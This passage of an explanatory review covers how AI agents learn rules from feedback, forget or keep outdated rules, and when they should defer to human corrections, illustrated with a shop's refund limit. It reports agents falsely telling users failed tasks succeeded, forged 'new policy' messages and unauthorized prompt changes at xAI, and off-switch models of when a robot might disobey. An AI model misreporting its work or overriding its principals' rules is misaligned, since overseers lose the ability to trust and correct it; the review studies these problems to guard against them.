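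Final scores on held-out cases were 0.833 with the pool and 0.800 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.10). The difference on the newest round of cases was not significant either, at 0.852 with the pool and 0.843 without it. The pool protects earlier fixes without noticeably slowing new learning, but the replay doesn't establish that it improves the agent's work on unfamiliar cases. Without the pool, the agent failed a growing share of the cases that reviewers had already corrected. A company that looked only at held-out scores would have missed this, because they rose slightly over the four rounds, from 0.786 to 0.800.

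A pool like this needs pruning when a rule changes, because a stored case with a refund approved on day 45 would make the shop's new 30-day limit look like a regression. ESCROW's published procedure has no step for this. The testing also costs ten to a hundred times as much as all the other steps together, which currently limits each run to a few hundred cases.

### Comparing edits case by case

An edit can raise a category's pass rate while breaking cases that used to pass. For example, ESCROW's gate would accept an edit that fixes ten routine cases and breaks nine other routine cases. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of loss in a system that accepts any edit that improves the average score. On five benchmarks, the accepted edits broke between 2.5% and 42.8% of the items the agent had previously got right.

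Their own gate compares the old and new skills on each item. If an edit fixes w items and breaks ℓ, the gate requires

w − λℓ > 0

where λ is at least 1, so that breaking an item costs at least as much as fixing one gains. The gate also limits the share of solved items that an edit may break, and it requires more fixes than chance would readily produce. With λ at 1, five fixes and three breakages are not enough, because eight coin tosses give five or more heads 36% of the time. Eight fixes and no breakages are enough, since eight heads in a row come up only 0.4% of the time.

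The researchers tried both gates with four language models on the five benchmarks. The stricter gate reduced breakages in 19 of the 20 combinations and matched the simpler gate in the other. With DeepSeek-V4 on LiveMath, a mathematics benchmark, breakages fell from 36.5% to zero and the final score rose from 34.15 to 48.78. The stricter gate had the best final score in all 20 combinations. These scores suggest that it did not prevent breakages simply by rejecting every edit.

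However, a statistical gate is poorly suited to rules that rarely apply. If fixes and breakages were equally likely, three fixes and no breakages would occur one time in eight, so a gate with a 5% threshold would reject the edit. If the shop has only three test cases for refunds between day 30 and day 60, the gate could keep the new limit out of the skill even though the company has already decided that the limit applies.

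Other systems use simpler checks. *GRASP* (2026) groups failures by type, such as a forgotten date filter, and tries each proposed edit on a held-out set of tasks before accepting it. The system in *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (2026) has a language model compare the old and new texts, and rejects edits that weaken useful rules without justification or fix only one case. Comparing texts can reveal a missing rule, but not whether the agent behaves differently.

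### When the written rule is wrong

Sometimes an agent follows its written rule exactly and still makes the wrong decision, as when it refuses a refund for the parcel that arrives on day 31. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the gap between written and intended rules, distinguishes execution failures, in which the agent breaks the written rule, from alignment failures, in which it obeys a flawed one. Practice at following the written rule can fix execution failures but reinforces alignment failures.

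The researchers found cases in τ-bench where the answer key contradicts the policy that the agent receives. The airline policy gives passengers with travel insurance a full refund for cancellations "given health or weather reasons", but the answer key also accepts a work conflict. The same policy offers compensation to passengers who complain about a delay and want to change or cancel their booking, while the answer key compensates eligible passengers who keep it. The retail policy lets customers exchange an item only for a different version of the same product, so someone with a broken chair could not get an identical replacement.

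The researchers identified four such gaps, which affected ten of the original tasks. For each task, they wrote three "sister tasks": a simplified version, a version with a different customer or product, and a harder version with distractions. An agent that had only memorised the original correction would tend to fail them.

PolicyBank stores a separate entry for each thing a tool can do, such as cancelling an insured booking. Each entry states when it applies, what the agent must check, who is eligible, and how the written policy differs from what the developer wants. The agent looks up entries during the conversation. After each task, a second model reviews the conversation and a developer's feedback, then adds an entry, revises one, or makes no change. The feedback includes a pass or fail grade and a short explanation of what the agent should have done.

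With Gemini 3 Pro, PolicyBank raised first-attempt success on the airline sister tasks from 1% to 74%. The same agent reached 90% when the researchers gave it their own corrected rules, so PolicyBank closed 82% of the gap, its best result. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 30% to 72% on the same tasks. Gemini was less consistent than its first-attempt rate suggests. With PolicyBank, it succeeded in all four attempts at a task 48% of the time, compared with 87% with the researchers' rules.

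The explanations were essential. When the feedback was only a pass or fail, Gemini's first-attempt success was 0.31, and there was no sister task that it got right on all four attempts. An agent that gets only a "fail" on a refused cancellation can't tell which clause was at fault, or whether any clause was.

A system can draw too broad a rule from a correction, even one that is well explained. After one correction about insurance, PolicyBank widened the list of acceptable reasons so far that the agent approved an ineligible voluntary cancellation. The next correction narrowed the entry to unforeseen circumstances. This kind of mistake does no harm in testing, but a live agent would have paid out the refund before anyone corrected it.

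PolicyBank assumes that a trusted developer gives the feedback before deployment, and leaves mistaken or malicious feedback to future work. This is a serious limit for a system that learns to set aside the written policy when a tester disagrees with it. For example, an airline may intend its insurance to cover only health and weather. A tester who thought it covered more would teach the agent to give refunds that nobody authorised, and good results on sister tasks would only confirm that the agent had learned the mistake. It would be safer for the people responsible for the policy to approve each change and correct the policy itself.

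### How repeated rewriting spoils lessons

PolicyBank's airline test had only 71 tasks, so it reveals little about what happens to stored lessons after hundreds of revisions. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, using 19 puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a benchmark in which the solver infers the rule behind patterns on a grid. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 without any stored lessons. The researchers then had it write lessons from the correct solutions and update them after every puzzle. After ten rounds, with these lessons in its prompt, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the repeated updating caused the drop.

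In a longer experiment, the researchers varied what GPT-5.4 could do with its lessons:

| What the agent stored | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Lessons that it could rewrite | 43.2% |
| New lessons added to old ones, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Lessons that it could add or delete but not rewrite | 64.0% |
| New lessons written without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Raw records of past puzzles, with no lessons | 76.6% |

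Zhang and colleagues found that models combined lessons from different kinds of task, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, and fitted lessons too closely to a narrow set of examples. In the shop, dropping a condition might turn "allow a late refund if the parcel arrived late" into "be flexible about late refunds". In a simulated online store, one stored procedure led the agent to keep clicking through pages of results without buying anything, and the agent's success rate rose when the researchers deleted that procedure.

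Newer models had the same problem when they managed their own memory. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%. GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro lost all of their gains.

Written lessons sometimes worked better than raw records. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, one method of writing lessons brought Claude Haiku 4.5 to 74%, while the best result from raw records was 70%. Records also accumulate without limit, and an agent can't read thousands of old tickets before answering each customer. The researchers recommend keeping the records and summarising them selectively, rather than after every task.

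These experiments used puzzles and simulated tasks, and the agents didn't have to retest their lessons before using them. ESCROW also rewrites its skills repeatedly, but it keeps the original cases and tests each new version against them. In its four-round replay, earlier fixes decayed when ESCROW no longer had the old cases to check against. A shop that uses either approach should keep each corrected ticket, the supervisor's explanation and the rule in force at the time, so that it can rebuild a skill that has gone wrong.

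### Checking rules with software

A skill written in ordinary language can contain two contradictory instructions, and nobody may notice until a case triggers both. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by storing learned rules in a formal language that software can check. The rules are part of an enforcement layer, not the agent's own skills.

In VEPA, a language model describes each of the agent's actions using a fixed set of fields, such as the recipient, the sensitivity of the data and whether anyone authorised the action. A rule specifies values for some of these fields and a decision to allow or refuse. After feedback, another language model proposes to add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules. Ordinary software then rejects any proposal that uses an undefined field or creates a conflict. Suppose the shop has a rule that refuses refunds after 30 days, and the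 model proposes one that allows refunds for damaged goods. The two rules give opposite decisions on a refund for a damaged lamp on day 40. The software would reject the proposal and report the conflict, and the model could then narrow one of the rules.

Rules that don't conflict can still be wrong, so VEPA also requires evidence. It estimates each rule's error rate from past cases, initially assuming that all error rates are equally likely, and activates the rule when the median estimate is 5% or less. This takes 13 supporting cases if no case contradicts the rule, about 32 if one does and about 51 if two do. The standard is fairly lenient because, at 13 cases, there is almost an even chance that the true error rate is above 5%, and the model may have written the rule to fit some of those cases.

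The researchers tested VEPA on recorded agent actions from three safety benchmarks. Its updates made 3.8% of previously correct decisions wrong, compared with 7.5% for AGrail and 8.5% for LiSA, which both store their guidance in ordinary language. The researchers also measured accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that here gives equal weight to allowing and refusing correctly. On the actions its rules covered, VEPA scored 0.86, LiSA 0.80 and AGrail 0.78. In a separate test, removing the software check lowered VEPA's score by 0.13, and removing the wait for evidence lowered it by 0.03.

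The checks can't catch a mistake in the first step, when a language model translates the action into fields. The fields also limit what VEPA can learn. If they don't include a delivery date, feedback can't produce a rule about late parcels. Waiting for 13 cases makes sense for rules that the system infers from feedback, but not for a limit that management has announced.

### Moving stable rules into the weights

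A company may want to train its most stable rules into the model's weights so that the agent no longer needs them in its context. *Joint Learning of Experiential Rules and Policies for Large Language Model Agents* (Ye and Yu, 2026) describes a method called JERP that revises written rules and trains the model at the same time. The agent attempts each task eight times, with the highest-scoring rules in its prompt. Training then makes the actions from better-than-average attempts more likely. Meanwhile, another language model compares the attempts with earlier successes and edits the rules. It can also merge similar rules and adjust their scores, and low-scoring rules eventually drop out.

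JERP completed 61.5% of tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, compared with 57.8% for a standard training method without written rules. In WebShop, a simulated online store, it completed 64.1%, compared with 56.2% for the standard method. The standard method did better on two of the six types of household chore, and JERP's advantage was mostly on chores with more steps. The agent improved more slowly when the researchers stopped updating the rules early in training.

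Ye and Yu suggest that reliable behaviour gradually passes from the written rules into the weights. But they did not test the trained model without the rules in its prompt, so it may still have depended on them. The rules also came from automatic scores for completing tasks, not from supervisors, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work for a company's prohibitions. A shop could check this by training the agent on its refund limit, deleting the limit from the prompt and rerunning its stored test cases. It should keep the written rule whatever the result, because the rule is easier to change than the weights.

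## Why agents keep following outdated rules

Suppose the shop's agent pays a refund on day 45, a week after the company cut the limit to 30 days. The agent may never have received the new limit, perhaps because someone forgot to update the skill it reads. Sending the rule again helps only in this case. The limit may instead be in the agent's notes but not among those it retrieved for this ticket, in which case the company has to change how it stores or searches the notes. Or the agent may have had the limit in its context and paid anyway. Then something else outweighed the rule, often the agent's own record of success under the old one.

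### How past success replaces checking

An agent trained by reinforcement learning can retain an old rule as a value estimate. Suppose it has paid 500 refunds between day 31 and day 60, each worth 1 point, and each such refund now also loses 5 points, for a net of −4. If the estimate is a plain average of all past results, it takes 125 more of these refunds to bring the average down to zero, the value of refusing. If each result instead moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards itself, three are enough. Both figures assume that supervisors catch every late refund, because each one they miss raises the estimate again.

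A language model with fixed weights chooses its next step based on everything in its context. If that includes a record of a similar task, the model tends to repeat what was done then. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) calls this *experience-following*. Copying saves effort and usually works, but a record of a successful refund in March doesn't show that the rule changed in April.

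In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured the harm this copying does when a tool changes without warning. They built a small calendar, task list and mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one calendar read an event's participants from a field called "attendees", and the other from "guests". In other pairs, the same number had a different meaning, so that priority 1 was the highest in one version and the lowest in the other. The services accepted requests in the old form and sent the usual confirmation, so a calendar could save an event without its participants and the agent would see no error.

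Six language models attempted the same final tasks under three conditions: right after completing a similar task on the current version (valid experience), right after completing one on the other version (out-of-date experience), and with no earlier task. The researchers counted an earlier task only if the agent got it right. They also ran every change in both directions, so a difference in difficulty between the versions can't explain the results.

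| What the agent could consult | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete documentation, giving a number's range but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete documentation, number with a new meaning | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| Complete documentation, new field or value listed only there | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Complete documentation, new field or value also in the tool's definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |

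When the documentation was incomplete, agents without experience had to guess what a number meant, and they were often right. Agents with outdated experience always used the old meaning on their first attempt. The last row is the most surprising, because about half of the agents failed even though the tool's definition, which the model receives along with the request, included the new field name.

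Agents with experience had largely stopped checking the documentation. Every agent without experience searched it before making a change when only the documentation listed the fields, and 70% did when a number had a new meaning. At most 6% of agents with experience did so, whether that experience was valid or out of date. Agents mentioned the earlier task in their written reasoning about equally often whether their experience was still valid or not (24% and 25%), so they don't seem to have noticed when it was out of date. One model did notice that the definition no longer listed a field, but used it anyway because the tool had accepted it before.

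The agents also usually reported their failures as successes. The agent told the user that it had done the task in 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation, and in 92% of failed runs with incomplete documentation. A supervisor who rated only these replies would reward the agents for following outdated rules.

More experience made the problem worse. Agents with out-of-date experience succeeded 46% of the time after one earlier task, 33% after three, and 26% after ten. In a separate test, agents needed their memory because the final task depended on information from the earlier one. Out-of-date experience lowered their success by 53 percentage points when it was in the same conversation, 27 when it was in a memory file, 20 when the agent retrieved parts of that file, and 30 when it was in a skill. Agents had copied the old field or value into most of their memory files.

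### Which remedies worked

Xu and colleagues tried several additions to the final task. A dash means they did not test the combination. The number of model calls is for complete documentation.

| Addition | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% | 4.0 |
| Version number and update notice | 50% | – | 3.9 |
| Instruction to read the documentation, in the system prompt | 29% | – | 4.0 |
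| The same instruction, in the request | 99% | 25% | 3.7 |
| The documentation itself, in the system prompt | 54% | – | 3.5 |
| The documentation itself, in the request | 99% | – | 2.9 |
| Tool returns what it has stored | 79% | – | 4.6 |
| Instruction to check the result and correct it | 91% | 69% | 6.5 |

The update notice announced a change without describing it. The system prompt holds the agent's standing instructions, and an instruction there to read the documentation made things worse. Agents followed it in 98% of earlier tasks but only 4% of final ones, possibly because the old documentation was still in the conversation and they treated the instruction as already carried out. The same instruction worked when it came with the request, if the documentation contained the answer. When nothing had changed, however, it raised model calls from 2.9 to 3.6 per task and increased the amount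 of text the model had to read by 40%.

Checking the result was the only remedy that helped much when the documentation was incomplete. It took 10.6 calls per task there, compared with 3.1 for an agent with valid experience. Checking works because the agent can see that the event has no participants. In one set of 350 runs with complete documentation, 94 of the 97 runs that used the old form and then checked the result succeeded, while 183 of the 184 that used the old form and didn't check failed.

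The six models' results differed widely. Qwen3.8-Flash, which checked its work after every change, succeeded in 93% of tasks even with out-of-date experience and incomplete documentation, while MiniMax-M3 succeeded in 1%. None of the models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, the tasks were short, and the researchers had not preregistered the tests with incomplete documentation.

### When the business changes its rules

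These experiments tested renamed fields rather than changes to a refund policy, and a company normally announces a new limit. The closest match to an announced limit is an agent that receives the current documentation but also has out-of-date experience. It succeeded 54% of the time with the documentation in its system prompt and 99% with it in the request. This suggests that the shop should attach the 30-day limit to each refund request as well as putting it in the agent's standing instructions. That is an inference, because Xu and colleagues did not test rules about what an agent may do, and a model may give more weight to an explicit prohibition than to a field name.

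Checking the result works less well for catching outdated rules. If the agent checks a refund it paid 45 days after the order, it will find that the customer received the right amount. The payment record doesn't show that the refund broke a rule, so the agent has to compare the order date with the current limit.

*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) changes business rules during its tests. One AI system, the builder, reads a fictional company's documents and staff chats and creates a customer-support agent. It then updates the agent five times as the rules change, making six stages in all, without a list of what has changed. The fictional airline has more than 10,000 documents, and each update changes between three and nine rules. Six builders each used six designs, and all the support agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A program checked whether each ticket ended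 in the correct state.

In four of the designs, the builder compiled the documents into notes, prompts or a graph of linked facts. In the other two, the support agent searched the raw documents. These are the shares of tickets that the agents handled correctly:

| Design | New rule | Unchanged rule | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph of linked facts | 59% | 53% | 55% |
| Compiled notes, file search | 57% | 56% | 51% |
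| Compiled prompts, no search | 57% | 54% | 51% |
| Compiled notes, search index | 49% | 45% | 46% |
| Raw documents, file search | 56% | 52% | 45% |
| Raw documents, search index | 47% | 41% | 34% |

Success was 11 to 13 points lower on changed rules than on new ones with raw documents, and 3 to 7 points lower (before rounding) with compiled material. A builder that compiles notes replaces the old rule at each stage, whereas a folder of raw documents keeps the old page beside the new one. But new and changed rules apply to different tickets, which may not be equally hard. Compared with unchanged rules, success on changed rules was 7 points lower for both raw designs, and between 5 points lower and 2 points higher for the compiled designs. This comparison still favours compiling, but by less. Devanathan and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so they can't tell how much the results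 would vary if a builder started again.

Agents failed more often as outdated versions of rules accumulated. Agents that had all the rules a ticket required succeeded about 70% of the time, but only about a third of the time if they also had six or more outdated versions. A few outdated versions did not always cause failures. On one hotel-refund ticket, agents with three or four passed all 14 attempts. The rules with the most outdated versions may also have been the most complicated, which could explain part of the difference.

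Some agents never received the new rules. In a test with a second fictional company, Claude Sonnet 5.5 selected documents by modification date, missed newly added files, and built an agent that did much worse. Far more often, the finished agent's files contained the rule, but the agent still got the ticket wrong. The agent failed about four in ten airline tickets even when it had every rule it needed.

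Deleting a rule can also bring an older one back into use. In another test, the researchers removed the clause that named the team responsible for exporting audit logs. The agent should then have left the team field alone or passed the case to a person. Agents from six of the seven builders failed all these tickets by choosing a team that appeared only in a note marked as no longer applicable.

### Recalling an update without acting on it

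A rule can be in an agent's files without the agent having read it during the conversation. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens once the new information is available. Its 400 scenarios concern personal facts. In one, a user says that they cycle to work and later mentions a broken leg. The researchers then ask whether the user still cycles, request a bicycle maintenance plan as if the user rode every day, and ask for a commuting plan without mentioning either fact.

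The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% of the answers right. When the new fact directly replaced the old one, such as a new home city, the model recognised the change 92% of the time and used it in a plan 71% of the time. When the question assumed that the old fact was still true, the model rejected that assumption only 30% of the time. When the effect was indirect, as with the broken leg, these scores were lower, at 69%, 55% and 14%. Labs have released stronger models since this test in spring 2026, so the differences between question types are more informative than the scores.

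Customers make the same kind of assumption when they write, "I'm on day 45, so I'm still within the refund period." An agent that can state the 30-day limit when asked might still accept this claim. A skill can also depend on the old 60-day limit without mentioning it, for example by telling the agent to remind customers in week six that they can still return an item.

Chao and colleagues also examined LightMem, a memory system that stores and retrieves facts for a language model. On the planning questions, it retrieved the new information 67.8% of the time, but 78.6% of the answers it gave with that information were still wrong. This was partly because of how it stored updates. When new information arrived, LightMem found the old entry in 60.5% of cases but classified only 3.3% of those entries as needing changes, so the old and new facts remained side by side.

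The researchers' own system, CUPMEM, decides which old memories are still valid as soon as new information arrives, and also searches related topics. With GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, it raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. It rejected at least 75% of false assumptions, compared with none for the model alone. On the planning questions, it scored only 32% for direct changes and 43% for indirect ones. Marking the old fact as outdated stopped the agent from agreeing with it, but often did not make the agent use the new fact.

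Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, found a similar gap in tasks that required tool calls. A simulated user agreed on a value with the agent, such as a refund amount, revised it in a later session, and then asked the agent to act on it. In the 55 cases where GPT-4.1-mini had retrieved the latest value, it used that value in 30 (55%). The true share is probably a little higher, because the tracing software sometimes missed values that the agent had reformatted. The agent could often also see the old value, with no date to show which was newer.

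Storage systems that overwrote old values were more reliable. Across three models, agents that searched past records succeeded in 30% to 95% of these tasks, depending on the model and the type of work. Those with a store that replaced old facts with new ones succeeded in 70% to 100%, and those with a summary that the system rewrote after every session succeeded in 80% to 100%. With GPT-4.1-mini, combining the fact store with a search of past records did worse than using the fact store alone, because the search brought back the old values.

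An agent may also have a good reason not to act on an update. In one test, Claude Opus 4.8 recalled a revised refund amount correctly but declined to pay it. The only evidence for the change was its own earlier messages repeating what the customer had told it, so it asked for a supervisor to confirm it. Mishra and Mishra point out that the test resembles an attempt to talk an agent into a larger payment. A company can help by sending rule updates through a channel that customers can't imitate.

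### What to delete, rewrite and recheck

The company should first make sure that the agent can no longer retrieve the old rule. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five memory systems loaded with revoked company policies and their replacements. One revoked policy, for example, let a single reviewer approve a software release. Two of the systems returned both versions and ranked the revoked one first in every scenario, although one did so only with its default filter switched off. In 43.1% of 1,620 trials, agents using these two systems took the action that the new policy prohibited. Telling the agents to ignore superseded policies reduced this only to 37.2%, because nothing in the retrieved text showed which policy was superseded. Removing revoked policies from the search results reduced it to zero.

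The shop may still need the old text to explain a past decision. *SkillCycle* (2026) describes a system that archives retired rules and no longer selects them for the agent. If the shop wants to honour the 60-day limit for purchases made before the change, it should write that condition into the new rule, because leaving both rules active would make the agent choose between them.

An agent can also relearn an old rule from old tickets. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) points out that deleting a rule does not change the records of what the agent did while following it, and the agent may later infer the same rule from those records. The paper's system writes fresh guidance for each task and then discards it, which did better than storing the guidance in all four comparisons, by 3 to 28 points. However, the tests included no rule changes, and fresh guidance based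 on March's tickets would still give the limit as 60 days. The shop should therefore keep refunds from days 31 to 60 out of the agent's examples and future training data, or label them with the limit that applied at the time.

The next job is to rewrite every skill, note and reply template that depends on the limit. The system in *TellOnce* (2026) compares each new correction with its existing rules, so that it can revise or replace a rule instead of adding one that contradicts it. It also uses a single version of the rules throughout each turn. Searching for "60 days" will find explicit mentions, but someone has to look for the week-six reminder and anything else that relies on the limit without stating it. Rewriting these from the new policy is safest, because an agent that keeps revising its own notes can lose the conditions attached to them.

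Agents can keep following a prohibition after the company has lifted it because they don't check whether it still applies. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six short notes and let them check the sources of two. One note contained a prohibition that a newer record had withdrawn. In the main experiment, agents followed the withdrawn prohibition 77.3% of the time, mostly because they hadn't checked that note. When Nakayashiki made sure they saw the newer record, 145 of 150 decisions followed it. Adding the date of the latest record to each note made no clear difference. In a follow-up test, telling agents to start by checking notes about limits or prohibitions raised correct decisions from 16 of 150 to all 150. Only three of the six notes in that test stated a limit, so the instruction would help less in a collection with hundreds of such notes.

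Companies shouldn't rely on the agent to discover outdated memories. In *CRAFT* (2026), scores after a rule change were around 0.3, and a method for detecting outdated memories improved a robot agent's score after unannounced changes by only 0.027. The people who change a rule know what the new rule replaces and can include that information in the update.

If training has put the old limit into the model's weights, the company can't remove it by deleting a line of text. It can retrain the model on cases decided under the new limit and have the refund tool block late payments in the meantime. It also has to correct its stored test cases, including any pool of earlier fixes like ESCROW's, before using them to judge the agent.

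The shop can then test refunds on days 30, 31, 45 and 60, looking at both what the agent paid and what it told the customer. The agent should have its real notes and history during these tests. When Xu and colleagues replaced the agents' own history with a handwritten one that included a check of the result, success after a silent change rose from 46% to 88% because the agents copied the check. A shop that tested with a handwritten history like that could wrongly conclude that its agent had adapted.

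## Should an agent adopt a new rule immediately?

If a shop cuts its refund limit from 60 days to 30, the agent should immediately stop paying refunds after 30 days, provided the change really came from the shop. If the shop instead raises the limit to 90 days, a short test is usually worth the delay, because a refund paid by mistake is hard to recover. Neither change needs to be trained into the model on the first day.

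### The case for obeying at once

The argument for immediate adoption has three premises. The person who issued the rule has authority over the agent. That person knows something the agent doesn't, for instance that a fraud ring is exploiting late refunds. And people can reverse the rule if it turns out to be a mistake. If all this is true, an agent that waits only goes on doing what the company has already decided against. The premises can fail separately:

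| Update | Authority | Knowledge | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake "new policy" pasted in by a customer | Missing | Missing | Poor if money goes out |
| Genuine rule, badly drafted | Present | Right about the aim, wrong about some cases | Good, once someone notices |
| Genuine rule that arrives halfway through a task | Present | May overlook tasks already begun | Poor if stopping does damage |
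| Genuine rule that starts next month | Present, but only from that date | Present | Fairly good |
| Manager's instruction that breaks the law or a higher rule | Missing for this instruction | May be present | Depends on the harm |

An agent can't recognise a forged update by its wording, because a forger can copy the company's style. Software outside the model should check who sent the update, whether that person may change refund rules, and whether the version is newer than the current one. If the check fails, the agent should keep the existing rule and report the message. Updates that restrict refunds need the same check, because someone could forge one to stop every refund in the shop.

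A badly drafted rule is harder to handle because it comes from people with the authority to set it. Suppose the notice says "no refunds after 30 days" without saying whether the days run from purchase or delivery. The agent shouldn't invent an answer and start paying. But if it refuses everyone without comment, it repeats the mistake on every ticket. It can hold the unclear payments, tell those customers that a person will decide, and report the ambiguity, while applying the limit where the wording is clear.

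If a rule arrives halfway through a task, stopping at once may be the most harmful option. Suppose the agent approved a refund on Sunday for a lamp bought 40 days earlier, and the customer has already posted it back. If the agent applies Monday's limit, the shop keeps both the lamp and the money. Whoever issues the update should specify whether it covers open cases. If they don't, the agent should bring the task to a safe stopping point and ask before the next step it can't undo.

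If a rule takes effect on a future date, the agent should store it immediately and apply it from that date. The agent also needs to be told which date counts, because "from 1 March" could refer to the purchase or to the refund request. A refund tool that compares dates is more reliable than a model that has to keep track of the current date.

A manager might tell the agent to refuse refunds that customers are legally owed for faulty goods. Even if the message is genuine, the manager has no authority to give that instruction. But the agent may have misread the law, so it shouldn't pay the refund on its own judgement either. It can decline to send the refusal, keep the case open and pass it to someone who can settle the conflict.

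### Two faulty updates at xAI

In 2025, xAI had two public failures with updates to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, the company said that on 14 May someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, instructing it to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated xAI's internal policies. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that this person had bypassed the company's review process. It also reported that in February Grok had briefly censored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed that on an employee who had pushed through an unapproved change.

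The May instruction arrived in the place where xAI's own instructions go, so Grok had no obvious way to distinguish it from a legitimate one. Checking the sender's identity might not have helped if the person had valid access. A company can guard against this by making the system reject any prompt change that a second person hasn't approved. xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts so that outsiders could review changes, and setting up a team to watch around the clock for problems that its automated systems missed.

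The second failure began on 7 July at about 11 p.m. An update to other code unexpectedly reactivated deprecated instructions, according to the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). KEYT reported that one instruction described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering. Grok produced antisemitic replies, and the update was live for 16 hours. NDTV quoted xAI as saying the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

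xAI did not describe the July update as unauthorised. The instructions were bad, and a check on the sender would have let them through. A test of Grok's replies to extremist posts might have caught them before release.

### Why an uncertain agent should defer

The best-known formal argument for accepting correction depends on people knowing something the agent doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering one action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow the action or switch the robot off. Switching the robot off has a value of zero.

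Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2

A person who never makes a mistake would allow the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains 4.8 by waiting, which is the expected loss that the person prevents. In general, the incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

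where U is the value of the action and π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of that value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is never negative if the person always decides correctly, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is true even if the robot is almost sure that the action is good.

The benefit comes from the connection between the person's decision and the value of the action. If lightning were to operate the switch, waiting could never beat the better of acting and switching off. People fall somewhere between a faultless judge and lightning. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

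6(1 − e) − 4.8e = 6 − 10.8e

This falls below 1.2 only when e exceeds about 44%, so deferring is better even with a rather poor supervisor. The kind of mistake also matters. If the supervisor stops every bad action but also blocks some good ones, deferring is better until they block 80% of the good ones. If they approve everything, the value of deferring is 1.2, so the robot gains nothing by it.

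A more confident robot has less reason to wait. If it thinks the action is good with probability 0.95, acting is worth 8.9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.1e, so an error rate of 6% is enough to make waiting worse than acting. A robot that is certain will defer only to someone who never errs. *The Off-Switch Game* accepts that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reached a similar result in a different model, in which a robot dealing with a person whose judgement is imperfect will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

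Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too uncertain asks so often that it stops being useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, because the robot needs some idea of which one to propose.

Unlike someone pressing an off switch, who is looking at the action, someone writing a rule decides before seeing the cases. The shop's fraud team may be right about late refunds in general and still know nothing about the parcel that arrived on day 31. The game therefore supports following the rule in ordinary cases and asking a person about odd ones. It gives the agent little reason to override the rule by itself, since a supervisor who reads the ticket is probably right much more than 56% of the time.

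### When disobedience would do better

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compared a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants. They defined the advantage of autonomy as

Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(order)]

where R is the value to the person. For a robot that always obeys, Δ is zero by definition. If the person sometimes gives bad orders and the robot has an accurate model of the person, the best robot does better than zero, so it must sometimes disobey. Over time, it learns enough to follow only the good orders.

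The result depends on how accurate the robot's model is. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out things the person cared about obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant factors obeyed more than necessary but still gained from their autonomy.

The shop's agent could easily have an incomplete model. Suppose it weighs customer satisfaction against the cost of refunds but doesn't know that card companies charge penalties for fraud. It would then be confident that the 30-day limit is a mistake, because it lacks the fact that explains the rule. Its disagreement is therefore weak evidence that the rule is wrong. Attaching a short reason to each update would help, as long as fraudsters couldn't learn from it what to avoid.

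Milli and colleagues also tested a way for a robot to detect when its model of human preferences is incomplete. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether each would make sense under some set of preferences its model allows. If too many don't, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped when the model was missing something and did no harm in the long run when it wasn't. The researchers concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

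### Objections to the models

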